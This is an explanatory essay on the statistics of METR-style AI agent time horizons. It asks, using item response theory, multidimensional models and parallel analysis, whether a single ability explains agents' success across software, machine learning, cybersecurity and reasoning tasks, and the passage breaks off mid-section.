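# Does one ability explain AI agents' success across task domains in time horizon estimates?

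## How a time horizon is fitted and where the single ability enters

An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025, and found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled roughly every seven months in between. METR has since added more agents to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because few of the tasks are long enough to test the strongest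 agents.

METR's tasks come from several task domains, meaning broad kinds of work: software engineering, machine learning research, cybersecurity and general reasoning. An agent might be strong in one domain and weak in another, but the time horizon can't show such a difference because it combines the agent's results in all the domains into one number. Whether one number is enough depends partly on how METR calculates it.

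### From runs to a horizon

METR first needs a human time for each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours average to two. If a task has no usable attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this applies to 29% of the current task set.

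The human task times come from people who know their field but not the particular codebase, so they reflect how long a task takes a capable newcomer. When METR gave contractors some issues from one of its own software repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

METR then tests each agent on the tasks, currently launching six independent runs per task (the 2025 study used about eight), and counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human performance.

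The last step is a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. For agent *j* and task *i* it is

$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta(\theta_j - x_i)$$

Here *p* is the probability of success, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. *x* is the base-2 logarithm of the task's human time, and θ is the base-2 logarithm of the agent's horizon. When *x* equals θ, the logit is zero and the chance of success is one half, which is what a 50% horizon means. The slope, β, is the amount the log-odds of success fall with each doubling of human time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

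Take an agent with a two-hour horizon. A 30-minute task lies two doublings below it, so the logit is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the predicted chance of success is 77%. An eight-hour task lies two doublings above, and the chance drops to 23%. The same arithmetic run backwards gives horizons at other success rates. An 80% chance needs a logit of 1.39, or 2.3 doublings, which puts this agent's 80% horizon at about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% figure. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, so the worked case is a typical one. (With natural logarithms throughout, as in some of METR's formulas, the same curve has a slope of about 0.87.)

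METR fits the curve by finding the θ and β that make an agent's record of successes and failures most probable. The single ability enters at this step, because runs from every domain go into the same calculation and human time is the only property of a task that the formula uses to predict success. For a given agent, the formula therefore predicts the same chance of success on a one-hour security puzzle as on a one-hour machine learning job.

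### The fit as item response theory

The curve has a long history in educational testing, under the name of item response theory (IRT). IRT models estimate the abilities of test-takers and the difficulties of test items together, from nothing more than who got what right. In the notation of Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, who apply the method to AI benchmarks, the common two-parameter version is

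$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = a_i(\theta_j - b_i)$$

Ability, θ, is an unobserved number that represents how capable a test-taker is. Difficulty, *b*, is on the same scale. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* defines it as the ability at which half of respondents answer the item correctly. Psychometricians call the remaining parameter, the slope *a*, discrimination because an item with a steep curve separates people just below its difficulty from people just above it. The scale has no natural units. Stretching it or shifting its zero point would not change the model's predictions, so an ability of 1.3 means nothing on its own.

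METR fits this model with one large change, using the logarithm of human time as a task's difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the agents' results, as IRT would. Ability is then expressed in hours and minutes, which people outside the field can understand. Kwa and colleagues point to another advantage, that one agent's horizon does not depend on how other agents performed, as it would if difficulty were estimated from all the agents' results.

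The drawback is that METR treats all tasks that take humans the same time as equally hard, as the reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also observes. Such tasks clearly differ in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds at around a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The curve predicts a success rate near 50% for every one of them, which is about right as an average over the group but describes most of the individual tasks poorly.

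METR's headline fit also differs from standard IRT in giving each agent, rather than each item, its own slope, which saves parameters when tasks far outnumber agents. Later analyses use one slope for all agents. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared about a dozen alternatives by leaving out one group of similar tasks at a time and predicting an agent's results on it from the rest. The shared slope predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian also found, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, that the shared slope beat the headline version on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

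What "ability" means depends on whether agents share a slope. With a shared slope of 0.6, an agent whose horizon is twice as long as another's has log-odds 0.6 higher on every task, so the ranking of agents is the same at every task length. With separate slopes, the curves can cross. An agent with a 90-minute horizon and a slope of 1.0 has a shorter 50% horizon than the two-hour agent above, but a longer 80% horizon, at about 34 minutes against 24. The headline fit therefore gives each agent a second number, its slope, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, not how success varies with the kind of work.

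### What the tasks are

The current suite dates from January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes its expansion from 170 tasks to 228, which Nguyen and Fithian group into 79 task families. Most of the tasks come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), the broadest of the suite's three parts. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine learning research problems, such as rewriting a training script to run faster. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) contains very short tasks that METR wrote to measure models as weak as GPT-2.

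| Part | Tasks | Share of suite | Human time | Task domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 157 | 69% | about 1 minute to 30 hours | software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
| SWAA | 66 | 29% | 1 to 30 seconds | single steps of software work, including simple arithmetic |
| RE-Bench | 5 | 2% | 8 hours each | machine learning research |

In one SWAA item, the agent has to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. In an HCAST task that takes a person about an hour, the agent has to infer rules from examples and write a program that uses them to convert data from one format to another. In another that takes eight hours, it has to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

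Kwa and colleagues name HCAST's four domains without giving each one's share, but they describe the whole suite as heavily skewed toward software engineering and machine learning research. The table also shows that the domains cover different ranges of human time. Cybersecurity and general reasoning appear only in HCAST, so they have no tasks much below a minute, while software engineering tasks start at one second. Machine learning has HCAST tasks of various lengths plus a group of tasks at exactly eight hours. Because the mix of domains changes with task length, a domain that is unusually hard for agents could bend the curve in a way that looks like an effect of length.

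METR groups closely similar tasks, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one, into task families, which are much smaller than domains. An agent that succeeds at one task in a family will often succeed at the others, so their results are partly redundant. METR therefore gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, which makes a family of 16 count as four tasks. It does not weight domains in a similar way, so adding 20 new cybersecurity families would give cybersecurity more influence on every agent's horizon.

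A few tasks can change a horizon estimate substantially. In the March note, METR recalculated horizons without the 34 tasks it has made public. Most agents' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced nearly all of the gap between this model and its predecessor on the public tasks to RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on three tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed at least half the time. METR takes this mainly as a sign of how noisy the estimate is with so few tasks, but also notes that the model seems especially good at optimisation problems. Such a specific strength would be some evidence against a single ability, but one agent and a handful of tasks are too few to settle the question. The commentary *How to game the METR plot* argues that, because of the same sensitivity, a developer that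 wanted a longer horizon should train on cybersecurity contests.

METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The best agents' horizons depend on these long tasks, and so partly on expert estimates of how long they take. METR estimates that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time, and that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three.

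### Two assumptions

The formula rests on two assumptions about domains. The first is that each agent has one ability. θ varies by agent but not by domain, so an agent's chance of success on a cybersecurity task depends on the same θ as its chance on a machine learning task. Psychometricians call such a test unidimensional, meaning that one ability per test-taker explains the results and no test-taker does systematically better or worse on some kinds of item than that ability predicts.

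The single-ability assumption affects whether a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. *State of the psychometric methods*, a review of IRT in health questionnaires, explains that when one dominant factor runs through a test, and the model's other conditions hold, estimates of the trait do not depend on which items the test contains. If this held for METR's tasks, METR could swap half its software tasks for cybersecurity tasks and, apart from noise, get the same horizons. If agents have several abilities, a horizon blends them in proportions set by METR's choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for a valid time horizon includes the question of whether one ability and one difficulty describe the results well or whether "more numbers" would fit significantly better. They assume that one of each is enough and study other matters.

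The second assumption is that human time converts to difficulty in the same way in every domain, so that an hour of security work is as hard for agents as an hour of programming. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite. Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of METR's original 170 tasks by analyzing AI models' results on several benchmarks together, and the logarithm of human time rose almost linearly with difficulty (R² = 0.81), though Nguyen and Fithian find the relation curved in places. But this pooled R² is weak evidence about individual domains, because human times in the suite differ by a factor of about 100,000. If every task in one domain were as hard as tasks that take humans twice as long in other domains, the R² would barely change. The assumption looks even weaker outside the suite, where horizons in some domains differ by orders of magnitude, according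 to a January 2026 METR note on the measure's limitations.

Either assumption can fail without the other. Suppose that cybersecurity tasks are as hard for every agent as tasks elsewhere that take humans twice as long. An agent with a four-hour horizon elsewhere then has a two-hour horizon in cybersecurity, and an agent with a two-hour horizon elsewhere has a one-hour horizon. The second assumption is false, but the first still holds, because the stronger agent is ahead by the same factor in both cases and correcting the human times would fix the fit. Now suppose instead that one agent has a four-hour horizon in cybersecurity and a one-hour horizon in machine learning, and another agent has the reverse. Both might have an overall horizon of about two hours, but no correction to the human times could make a single ability fit both agents. One agent's results can't distinguish the two situations,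 since a poor result in cybersecurity could mean that the domain is hard for every agent or that this agent is weak at it. METR's headline fit has the same limitation because it treats each agent separately. Distinguishing the situations requires several agents' results on the same tasks and a model that accounts for the domain.

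## Models that let ability differ by domain

Analysts can add a term for the domain to METR's formula in several ways. They can let domains differ only in difficulty, give agents several separate abilities, or choose something in between. Each addition allows a pattern in the horizons that the simpler model rules out, so these patterns show what would count as evidence against a single ability.

If agents A, B and C have software horizons of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, a model with one ability per agent and no domain term, logit *p* = β(θ_j − x_i), predicts the same horizons for them in cybersecurity.

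### Harder domains, same ability

The smallest change is a shared domain shift, δ, which makes a domain harder or easier for its human time by the same amount for every agent:

$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = \beta(\theta_j - x_i - \delta_d)$$

Here *d* is the domain of task *i*, and δ_d is the number of doublings by which its tasks are harder than expected from their human times. Adding the same constant to every δ and every θ does not change the predictions, so δ can be set to zero for software, which makes θ the base-2 logarithm of an agent's software horizon. The logit is zero where x = θ_j − δ_d, so an agent's horizon in domain *d* is its software horizon divided by 2 to the power δ_d. If cybersecurity has a shift of two doublings, A, B and C have cybersecurity horizons of 7.5, 15 and 30 minutes, each a quarter of that agent's software horizon.

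All agents can have much shorter horizons in one domain than in another even if a single ability explains their success in both. METR reports that horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. This difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings doesn't show whether the agents that are best at software are also best at computer use.

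Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty shift by task family rather than by domain. In their fullest model, a task's difficulty is a smooth function of its human time, plus an amount shared by its whole family, plus an amount of its own. All three are the same for every AI model, so a family can be harder than its human times suggest for all AI models, but not for just one. A separate parameter accounts for the tendency of repeated runs of one AI model on one task to agree. It absorbs some of the mismatch between particular AI models and tasks, but it doesn't identify which kinds of task an AI model is good at.

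### Different growth rates, still one ability

Under a shared shift, horizons in all domains double at the same pace. To let the pace vary, give each domain its own slope, β_d, and its own loading, λ_d, which is the weight that ability has in that domain:

$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = \lambda_d\theta_j - \beta_d x_i - c_d$$

The constant *c* does the work of the shift. (Setting λ_d and β_d to β everywhere, and c_d to βδ_d, gives back the previous formula.) The horizon H is again the human time at which the logit is zero:

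$$\log_2 H_{jd} = \frac{\lambda_d\theta_j - c_d}{\beta_d}$$

Now suppose that the ability of the best agents rises steadily, by *g* units a month. The logarithm of their horizon in domain *d* then rises by gλ_d/β_d a month, and the doubling time is

$$T_d = \frac{\beta_d}{g\,\lambda_d}$$

Each agent still has only one ability, θ. When λ equals β and *c* is zero in software, θ is still the logarithm of the software horizon, and a seven-month doubling time means that *g* is 1/7. Horizons in cybersecurity then double every 4.7 months if λ/β is 1.5 there, or every 14 months if it is 0.5.

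A domain can have a short doubling time because success depends more strongly on ability (a high λ) or because success falls off slowly as tasks get longer (a low β). With a low β, the same gain in log-odds extends the horizon by more doublings. Something like this happens within METR's own suite, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If most of a domain's tasks fell in such a range, its horizons would grow quickly without any unusual gain in ability.

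### Agents with their own strengths

A fourth agent, D, has a horizon of 60 minutes in both software and cybersecurity. The table gives the cybersecurity horizons, in minutes, that each one-ability model predicts from the software horizons. The example with unequal growth uses a λ/β of 1.5 and the constant that fits agent B.

| Agent | Software horizon | Predicted: no domain term | Predicted: shift of two doublings | Predicted: unequal growth | Actual |
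|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 120 | 120 | 30 | 42 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 60 |

B and D have the same software horizon, so any of these models gives them the same θ and the same predicted cybersecurity horizon, whatever the shift, loading and slope. With a slope of 0.6, both agents succeed half the time on a one-hour software task, but on a one-hour security task D succeeds half the time and B only 23% of the time.

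Fitting a shared shift to all four agents by least squares on the log horizons would give a compromise of 1.5 doublings. The fitted horizons would be 50 minutes in software and 18 minutes in cybersecurity for B, and 101 and 36 minutes for D, and all four would be wrong.

What D needs is an agent-by-domain effect, *u*, which is the number of doublings by which an agent does better or worse in a domain than its overall ability predicts:

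$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = \beta(\theta_j - x_i - \delta_d + u_{jd})$$

The model fits all eight horizons exactly if the shift stays at two doublings and D has an effect of +2 in cybersecurity. It also fits exactly with a shift of 1.5, an effect of +1.5 for D and −0.5 for each of the other agents. Saying that D is unusually good at security is equivalent here to saying that A, B and C are unusually bad at it, because only the differences between agents affect the predictions.

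A single ability that helps in every domain is compatible with horizons that differ between domains or grow at different rates, but it would put the agents in the same order everywhere. In the example, C has a longer horizon than D in software (120 minutes to 60) but a shorter one in cybersecurity (30 minutes to 60). A single ability would also put the agents on one line in a plot of log cybersecurity horizon against log software horizon. The line has a slope of one if every agent's horizon differs by the same factor between the two domains, and another slope if the horizons grow at different rates. It curves if the relation between human time and difficulty bends. A, B and C lie on such a line, but D is two doublings above it.

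Scatter around the line is a more sensitive sign of domain-specific ability than changes in ranking. METR's horizons span almost 12 doublings from GPT-2 to o3, so agent-by-domain effects of one doubling would reorder only agents of nearly equal ability, and the rankings in two domains would still agree almost perfectly. But noise also causes scatter and changes in ranking. METR says that its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, even when the fit includes tasks from every domain, and a horizon from one domain rests on fewer tasks. C and D, which differ by one doubling in each domain, could easily swap ranks by chance.

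### Tasks that draw on several abilities

Domain labels are crude. Finding a flaw in a web server and writing a program to exploit it counts as cybersecurity, but much of the work is ordinary programming. Multidimensional IRT deals with this by giving every agent several abilities and every task its own set of loadings, one per ability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory – A Statistical Framework for Educational and Psychological Measurement*, give the standard form, which for *K* abilities is

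$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = a_{i1}\theta_{j1} + \dots + a_{iK}\theta_{jK} - b_i$$

Suppose that B and D have the same programming ability and that D's security ability is two units higher. They have equal chances on a pure programming task, with loadings of 0.6 on programming and 0 on security. If the web server task has loadings of 0.3 and 0.3, D's log-odds are 0.6 higher than B's, so its odds of success are 1.8 times as high. On a pure security task, with loadings of 0 and 0.6, D's log-odds are 1.2 higher and its odds are 3.3 times as high. D's advantage now depends on which abilities the task requires rather than on its domain label. The agent-by-domain model is the special case in which each domain has its own ability and each task loads only on that of its domain.

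In the bifactor model, each task loads on a general ability and on one domain ability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, apply it to AI benchmarks, with a separate ability for each benchmark. In the notation used here, with a general ability θ_j0, it is

$$\operatorname{logit} p_{ij} = a_{i0}\theta_{j0} + a_{id}\theta_{jd} - b_i$$

Here, unlike before, the domain ability θ_jd covers only what the general ability leaves unexplained, so a value of zero means that the agent does as well in the domain as its general ability predicts. The size of the domain abilities relative to the general one therefore shows how much a single-number summary misses.

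Hardy and colleagues compared the bifactor model with five other structures, using results from more than 4,000 openly released language models on a public leaderboard. The alternatives included a single ability, unrelated abilities for the six benchmarks, and a hierarchy in which general ability affects answers only through the benchmark abilities. The most flexible was a bifactor model whose benchmark abilities could also correlate with one another. It matched the correlations among questions slightly better than the plain bifactor model but was much worse at predicting held-out answers. Given one correct and one incorrect held-out answer, it would assign the correct one a higher probability of success 77% of the time, compared with 95% for the plain bifactor model and 90% for the single-ability model.

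They also found that abilities grow at different rates. A tenfold increase in a model's parameters went with a rise of 1.05 in general ability and a further 0.52 in the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but with almost no change in most of the other specific abilities. Unequal doubling times are therefore weak evidence in either direction, because they can result from a single ability with unequal loadings or from domain abilities that grow at different rates. Checking whether agents with the same software horizon also have the same horizon in other domains would distinguish the two explanations.

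### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

The formulas above add abilities together, so an agent can offset a weakness in one with strength in another. Psychometricians call such models compensatory. In a non-compensatory model, the agent has to meet each requirement separately, and its chance of success is the product of the separate chances:

$$p_{ij} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_{ik}(\theta_{jk}-b_{ik})}}$$

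*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A pupil who can't handle fractions will fail to solve it, however good they are at equations.

The choice between compensatory and non-compensatory models matters most for agents that are much stronger in some domains than others. Suppose a task needs programming and security skills, and an agent is 3 logits above the requirement for programming and 3 below it for security. In a compensatory model with equal weights, these margins cancel and the agent succeeds half the time. In a non-compensatory model, its chances of meeting the two requirements are 95% and 5%, and it succeeds about 4.5% of the time. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with one adjustable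 setting, which moves the result between the average of the margins and the lowest margin alone. At the intermediate setting the paper uses, this agent would succeed about 9% of the time.

Tamano and colleagues review earlier simulations that fitted a compensatory model to non-compensatory tasks. The errors were small on average, especially when the skills were highly correlated, but the model substantially underestimated the stronger skill of people who were good at one thing and bad at another. Their own analysis explains this underestimate and also finds a slight overestimate for people near the average on both skills. A compensatory model of AI agents could therefore fit well overall while understating the strengths of uneven agents, which are the ones that provide evidence for several abilities.

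Some evidence suggests that AI models face separate requirements, at least in planning puzzles. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 openly available models, under several prompting conditions, on 1,040 questions of eight types. A non-compensatory model with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than a model with one, with an average log loss of 0.325 against 0.357. Adding a third ability lowered the loss only to 0.321, and adding a fourth lowered it to 0.319. One of the two abilities concerns single steps, such as whether an action is possible now, and it improved with model size and step-by-step reasoning. The other concerns what can be reached from a given state, and hardly improved.

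Huang and colleagues also report that a compensatory model with two abilities barely beat a single ability (0.353), and they conclude that the two abilities can't substitute for each other. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because their compensatory formula gives both abilities the same weight on every question. Only the sum of the abilities affects the predictions, and that sum is one number per model, so the formula has the same range of predictions as the one-ability formula. A compensatory model with separate loadings for each question might have done much better. The gain from the non-compensatory model is still real, and it comes from a single kind of work, so there may be more than one ability even within what METR would call one domain.

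### Estimating domain abilities from few tasks

Agent-by-domain effects are hard to estimate because there are many of them relative to the data. With the 26 AI models in Nguyen and Fithian's data and METR's four domains, there are 75 effects (25 × 3, after allowing for overall abilities and shared domain shifts) to estimate from 79 task families. Fitting each domain separately would give very noisy results for the domains with few tasks. Leaving the effects out would assume, without testing it, that one ability explains success across domains.

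Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It treats the effects as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and pulls each estimate toward zero according to how noisy it is. If an agent's results in a domain suggest an effect of ũ, with standard error *s*, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat u_{jd} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,\tilde u_{jd}$$

For D, ũ in cybersecurity is two doublings. If its standard error is one doubling and τ is 0.5, the estimate shrinks to 0.4 doublings. If enough security tasks were added to cut the standard error to 0.25, the estimate would be 1.6 doublings. The analyst estimates τ from all the agents together. It is the most useful number in the model because it measures how much agents' domain profiles differ beyond estimation error. Shared shifts are enough if τ is close to zero, but as τ grows, the fit approaches a separate ability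 for each domain.

METR has already done something similar with slopes. It pulled each agent's slope toward the average and reports that predictions for held-out task families kept improving as the pull got stronger, so it tried a single slope for all agents. The value that slopes are pulled toward also matters. Until March 2026, METR's code mistakenly pulled them toward zero, and correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

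Work on question-and-answer benchmarks uses the same idea. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) fits a modified bifactor model and shrinks it toward a one-ability model, which stabilises the estimates when a language model has answered few questions. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) estimates overall and domain scores for 4,272 language models in 56 subjects by assuming that the subjects share a small number of underlying dimensions. It avoids the usual assumption of a normal distribution, because language models' capabilities may be skewed or clustered. This could also be true of agents. If two developers train heavily on security and the others don't, the security effects will form two groups, and a normal distribution with a small τ will shrink the effects for those two developers' agents too much.

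### Why several abilities are hard to pin down

Even unlimited data could not show which abilities agents have, because the same model can be described in terms of different ones. Suppose that agents have a software ability *s* and a security ability *c*, each with a loading of 0.6 on the tasks of its own domain. If *g* is the average of the two and *h* is half their difference, then s = g + h and c = g − h. Software tasks have loadings of 0.6 on both *g* and *h*, and security tasks have loadings of 0.6 on *g* and −0.6 on *h*. The predicted probabilities do not change, so no set of results could distinguish two domain abilities from one general ability plus a leaning toward software or security.

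Psychometricians call this rotational indeterminacy because switching between such descriptions amounts to rotating the axes along which one measures ability. Removing it requires constraints from outside the results, and *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) shows that a model with *K* abilities needs at least *K*² of them, so at least four for two abilities and 16 for four.

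One way to choose the rotation is to use the design of the test. Chen and colleagues explain that a table of which items measure which abilities fixes the other loadings at zero, and with a suitable design no other rotation keeps those zeros. METR's domain labels could serve as such a table. Without one, analysts usually search for the rotation with the most loadings near zero, so that each ability affects only a small set of items, as *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) describes. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a large multiple-choice benchmark, rejects that approach because its abilities come out of the analysis and so can't be a hypothesis that the data might refute. The audit instead uses the subject groups chosen by the benchmark's designers, which requires the labels to be right. If many of METR's security tasks are mostly programming, a "security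 ability" will largely measure programming ability, and the agents' profiles will look more even than they are.

The tasks also have to separate the abilities. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) gives a bare minimum of two items for each domain ability. Near-duplicates from one task family would add little toward that minimum. Tasks that mix abilities can help if the mixtures differ. *Structured Latent Factor Analysis for Large-scale Data* (2017) shows that a test can identify three abilities even if every item measures two of them, as long as all three pairs occur often enough. Abilities are hard to separate when the difficult tasks in a suite require all of them at once. Prunty and colleagues had this problem when they rated about 19,500 benchmark questions on 16 cognitive capabilities. Questions that required a high level of one capability tended to require a high level of the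 others, and the researchers had to merge the 16 into eight. METR's long tasks may have the same problem, since a day of machine learning research includes a lot of software engineering.

A shortage of agents is harder to fix. Researchers can distinguish two abilities only if some agents are strong in one and weak in the other, but newer agents tend to be better at everything. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), for example, analyses 29 language models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many disciplines. A simulation showed that these data could indicate that separate domain abilities correlated at 0.8 or less were unlikely, but could not rule out more closely correlated ones.

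Even when abilities in two domains correlate above 0.8, an agent's horizons in those domains can differ enough to matter. Suppose agents' log horizons have a standard deviation of three doublings in each domain, which is plausible for a set running from GPT-2 to recent agents, and the correlation between the domains is 0.9. Predicting an agent's horizon in one domain from its horizon in the other would then typically be off by 3 × √(1 − 0.81) = 1.3 doublings, or a factor of about 2.5. A study of 29 models could fail to detect that two abilities this highly correlated are distinct.

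Prunty and colleagues point out that one agent's results can't show whether it succeeds because a capability carries more weight in the tasks or because the agent has more of it. They fix the weights and the slope in advance, because one agent's results also can't separate the slope from the scale of the capabilities and demands. METR, by contrast, can estimate an agent's slope and horizon in each domain from that agent's runs alone, because human time comes in known units. But those runs give only the combined value θ_j − δ_d + u_jd for each domain, and they contain no information about the loading λ_d, which depends on how results change from one agent to another.

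Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 agents with known capabilities to measure how much a common reference point helps. When each agent had its own intercept, a constant added to all its logits, the fit recovered the agents' relative strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values. It recovered their overall levels poorly, with a correlation of 0.12, because raising all of an agent's capabilities and lowering its intercept by the same amount changes no prediction. With one intercept for all agents, the correlation for levels rose to 0.98, while the one for relative strengths and weaknesses stayed at 0.92. These are best-case figures because the simulated answers came from the same model that was then fitted, and real agents may not follow that model's rule for combining capabilities.

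## How to test how many abilities there are

Agent D's strength in security was easy to see because the horizons in that example had no error. Real horizons are noisy, so an analyst has to decide whether they differ from what a single ability predicts by more than chance would produce. The tests for this use a property that psychometricians call local independence. If there is only one ability, then among agents of equal ability, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another.

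Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, explain that local independence can fail because items draw on different abilities, or because two items are so similar that the answer to one largely determines the answer to the other. METR's 3×3 and 5×5 crosswords are similar in this way. An analyst therefore has to avoid mistaking near-duplicate tasks within a family for evidence of a second ability.

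### Eigenvalues and parallel analysis

The input is a table with a row for each agent and a column for each score, which can be a result on one task or a log horizon in one domain. The analyst computes the correlation between every pair of columns and then the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. The largest eigenvalue is the variance of the first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most between agents. The second largest is the variance of the weighted sum that varies most between agents while being uncorrelated with the first component, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of scores, and if the scores are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1.

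Suppose there are three software scores and three security scores, with correlations of 0.8 within a domain and 0.5 between domains. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 4.1, 1.1 and 0.2 (four times). The first component adds up all six scores, and the second subtracts the security scores from the software scores. The two underlying abilities correlate at 0.5/0.8 = 0.63. If the correlation between domains were 0.7, the abilities would correlate at 0.88 and the second eigenvalue would drop to 0.5. Both cases have two abilities, but the second ability is much harder to detect when the two are closely correlated.

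Analysts have several rules for deciding how large an eigenvalue must be to count. Under the Kaiser rule, any eigenvalue above 1 counts. In the scree test, the analyst looks for a bend in a plot of the eigenvalues. John Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, compares the eigenvalues with those of random data. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes the procedure. The analyst generates, say, 100 tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real table and computes their eigenvalues. The first real eigenvalue counts if it exceeds the mean or the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues from the random tables. The second is compared with the second random eigenvalues in the same way, and so on until one falls short. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* reports that in simulations with 200 cases and four true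 factors, parallel analysis on components recovered the right number very well, while the Kaiser rule gave too many.

With 26 agents and six random scores, the second eigenvalue averages about 1.3. The example's second eigenvalue of 1.1 is lower, so the analyst would keep one dimension even though the abilities correlate at only 0.63. Using all 228 METR tasks as columns doesn't make up for having so few agents. Random results from 26 agents on 228 tasks would give a first eigenvalue of about 16, so a dimension would need as much variance as 16 tasks to stand out.

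Parallel analysis also sets a high bar for a second dimension when the first is strong. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied it to 96 configurations of language models scored on 12 benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, which left a total of 2.47 for the other eleven. To count as a second dimension, the second eigenvalue would have had to exceed 1.57, the cut-off from random data, which is 64% of that remainder.

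Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, call it shadowing when a strong factor hides a weaker one, and propose removing the strong factor from the data before testing for the next. In the simulations of *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), a strong signal hid a weaker one only when it was more than four times as strong. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) notes that even the improved versions of parallel analysis suffer from shadowing. Shadowing is likely for agents whose horizons run from seconds to hours, because their differences in overall ability are much larger than any plausible differences between domains.

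### Factors instead of components

A component is a weighted sum of the scores, so it includes some of whatever is peculiar to each score. Factor analysis separates the shared part from the rest. For one factor, the model of agent *j*'s standardised score in domain *d* is

$$z_{jd} = \lambda_d f_j + e_{jd}$$

where *f* is the factor, λ is the domain's loading on it, and *e* is unique to the domain. The model implies that two domains correlate at the product of their loadings. If four domains all correlate at 0.8, each loading is √0.8 = 0.89 and the factor explains 80% of the variance. The first component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 and takes 85%.

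Researchers often report the first factor's share of the *common* variance instead. This share is 100% whenever they extract only one factor, as Zhu points out, so it means little unless they also report how many factors they extracted.

The unique part *e* contains both measurement error and any ability that matters in only one domain. With a single score per domain, neither factor analysis nor principal component analysis can separate the two. The remaining 20% in the example could be pure noise or four real abilities, each specific to one domain. To find out, an analyst needs at least two scores per domain, such as security horizons from two separate halves of the security task families. If the two security scores correlate more closely with each other than expected from their correlations with software, agents differ in something specific to security.

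The evidence slightly favours components over factors for counting dimensions. *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* found that parallel analysis was more accurate overall with components than with factors in simulated questionnaires. But *Searching for G* warns that the component version tends to keep only one dimension when factors are highly correlated, as we should expect them to be with agents.

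### Correlations among residuals

Yen's Q3 statistic starts from a fitted one-ability model and examines what the model fails to predict. For each agent *j* and task *i*, the residual is the result minus the predicted chance of success, and Q3 is the correlation of two tasks' residuals across agents:

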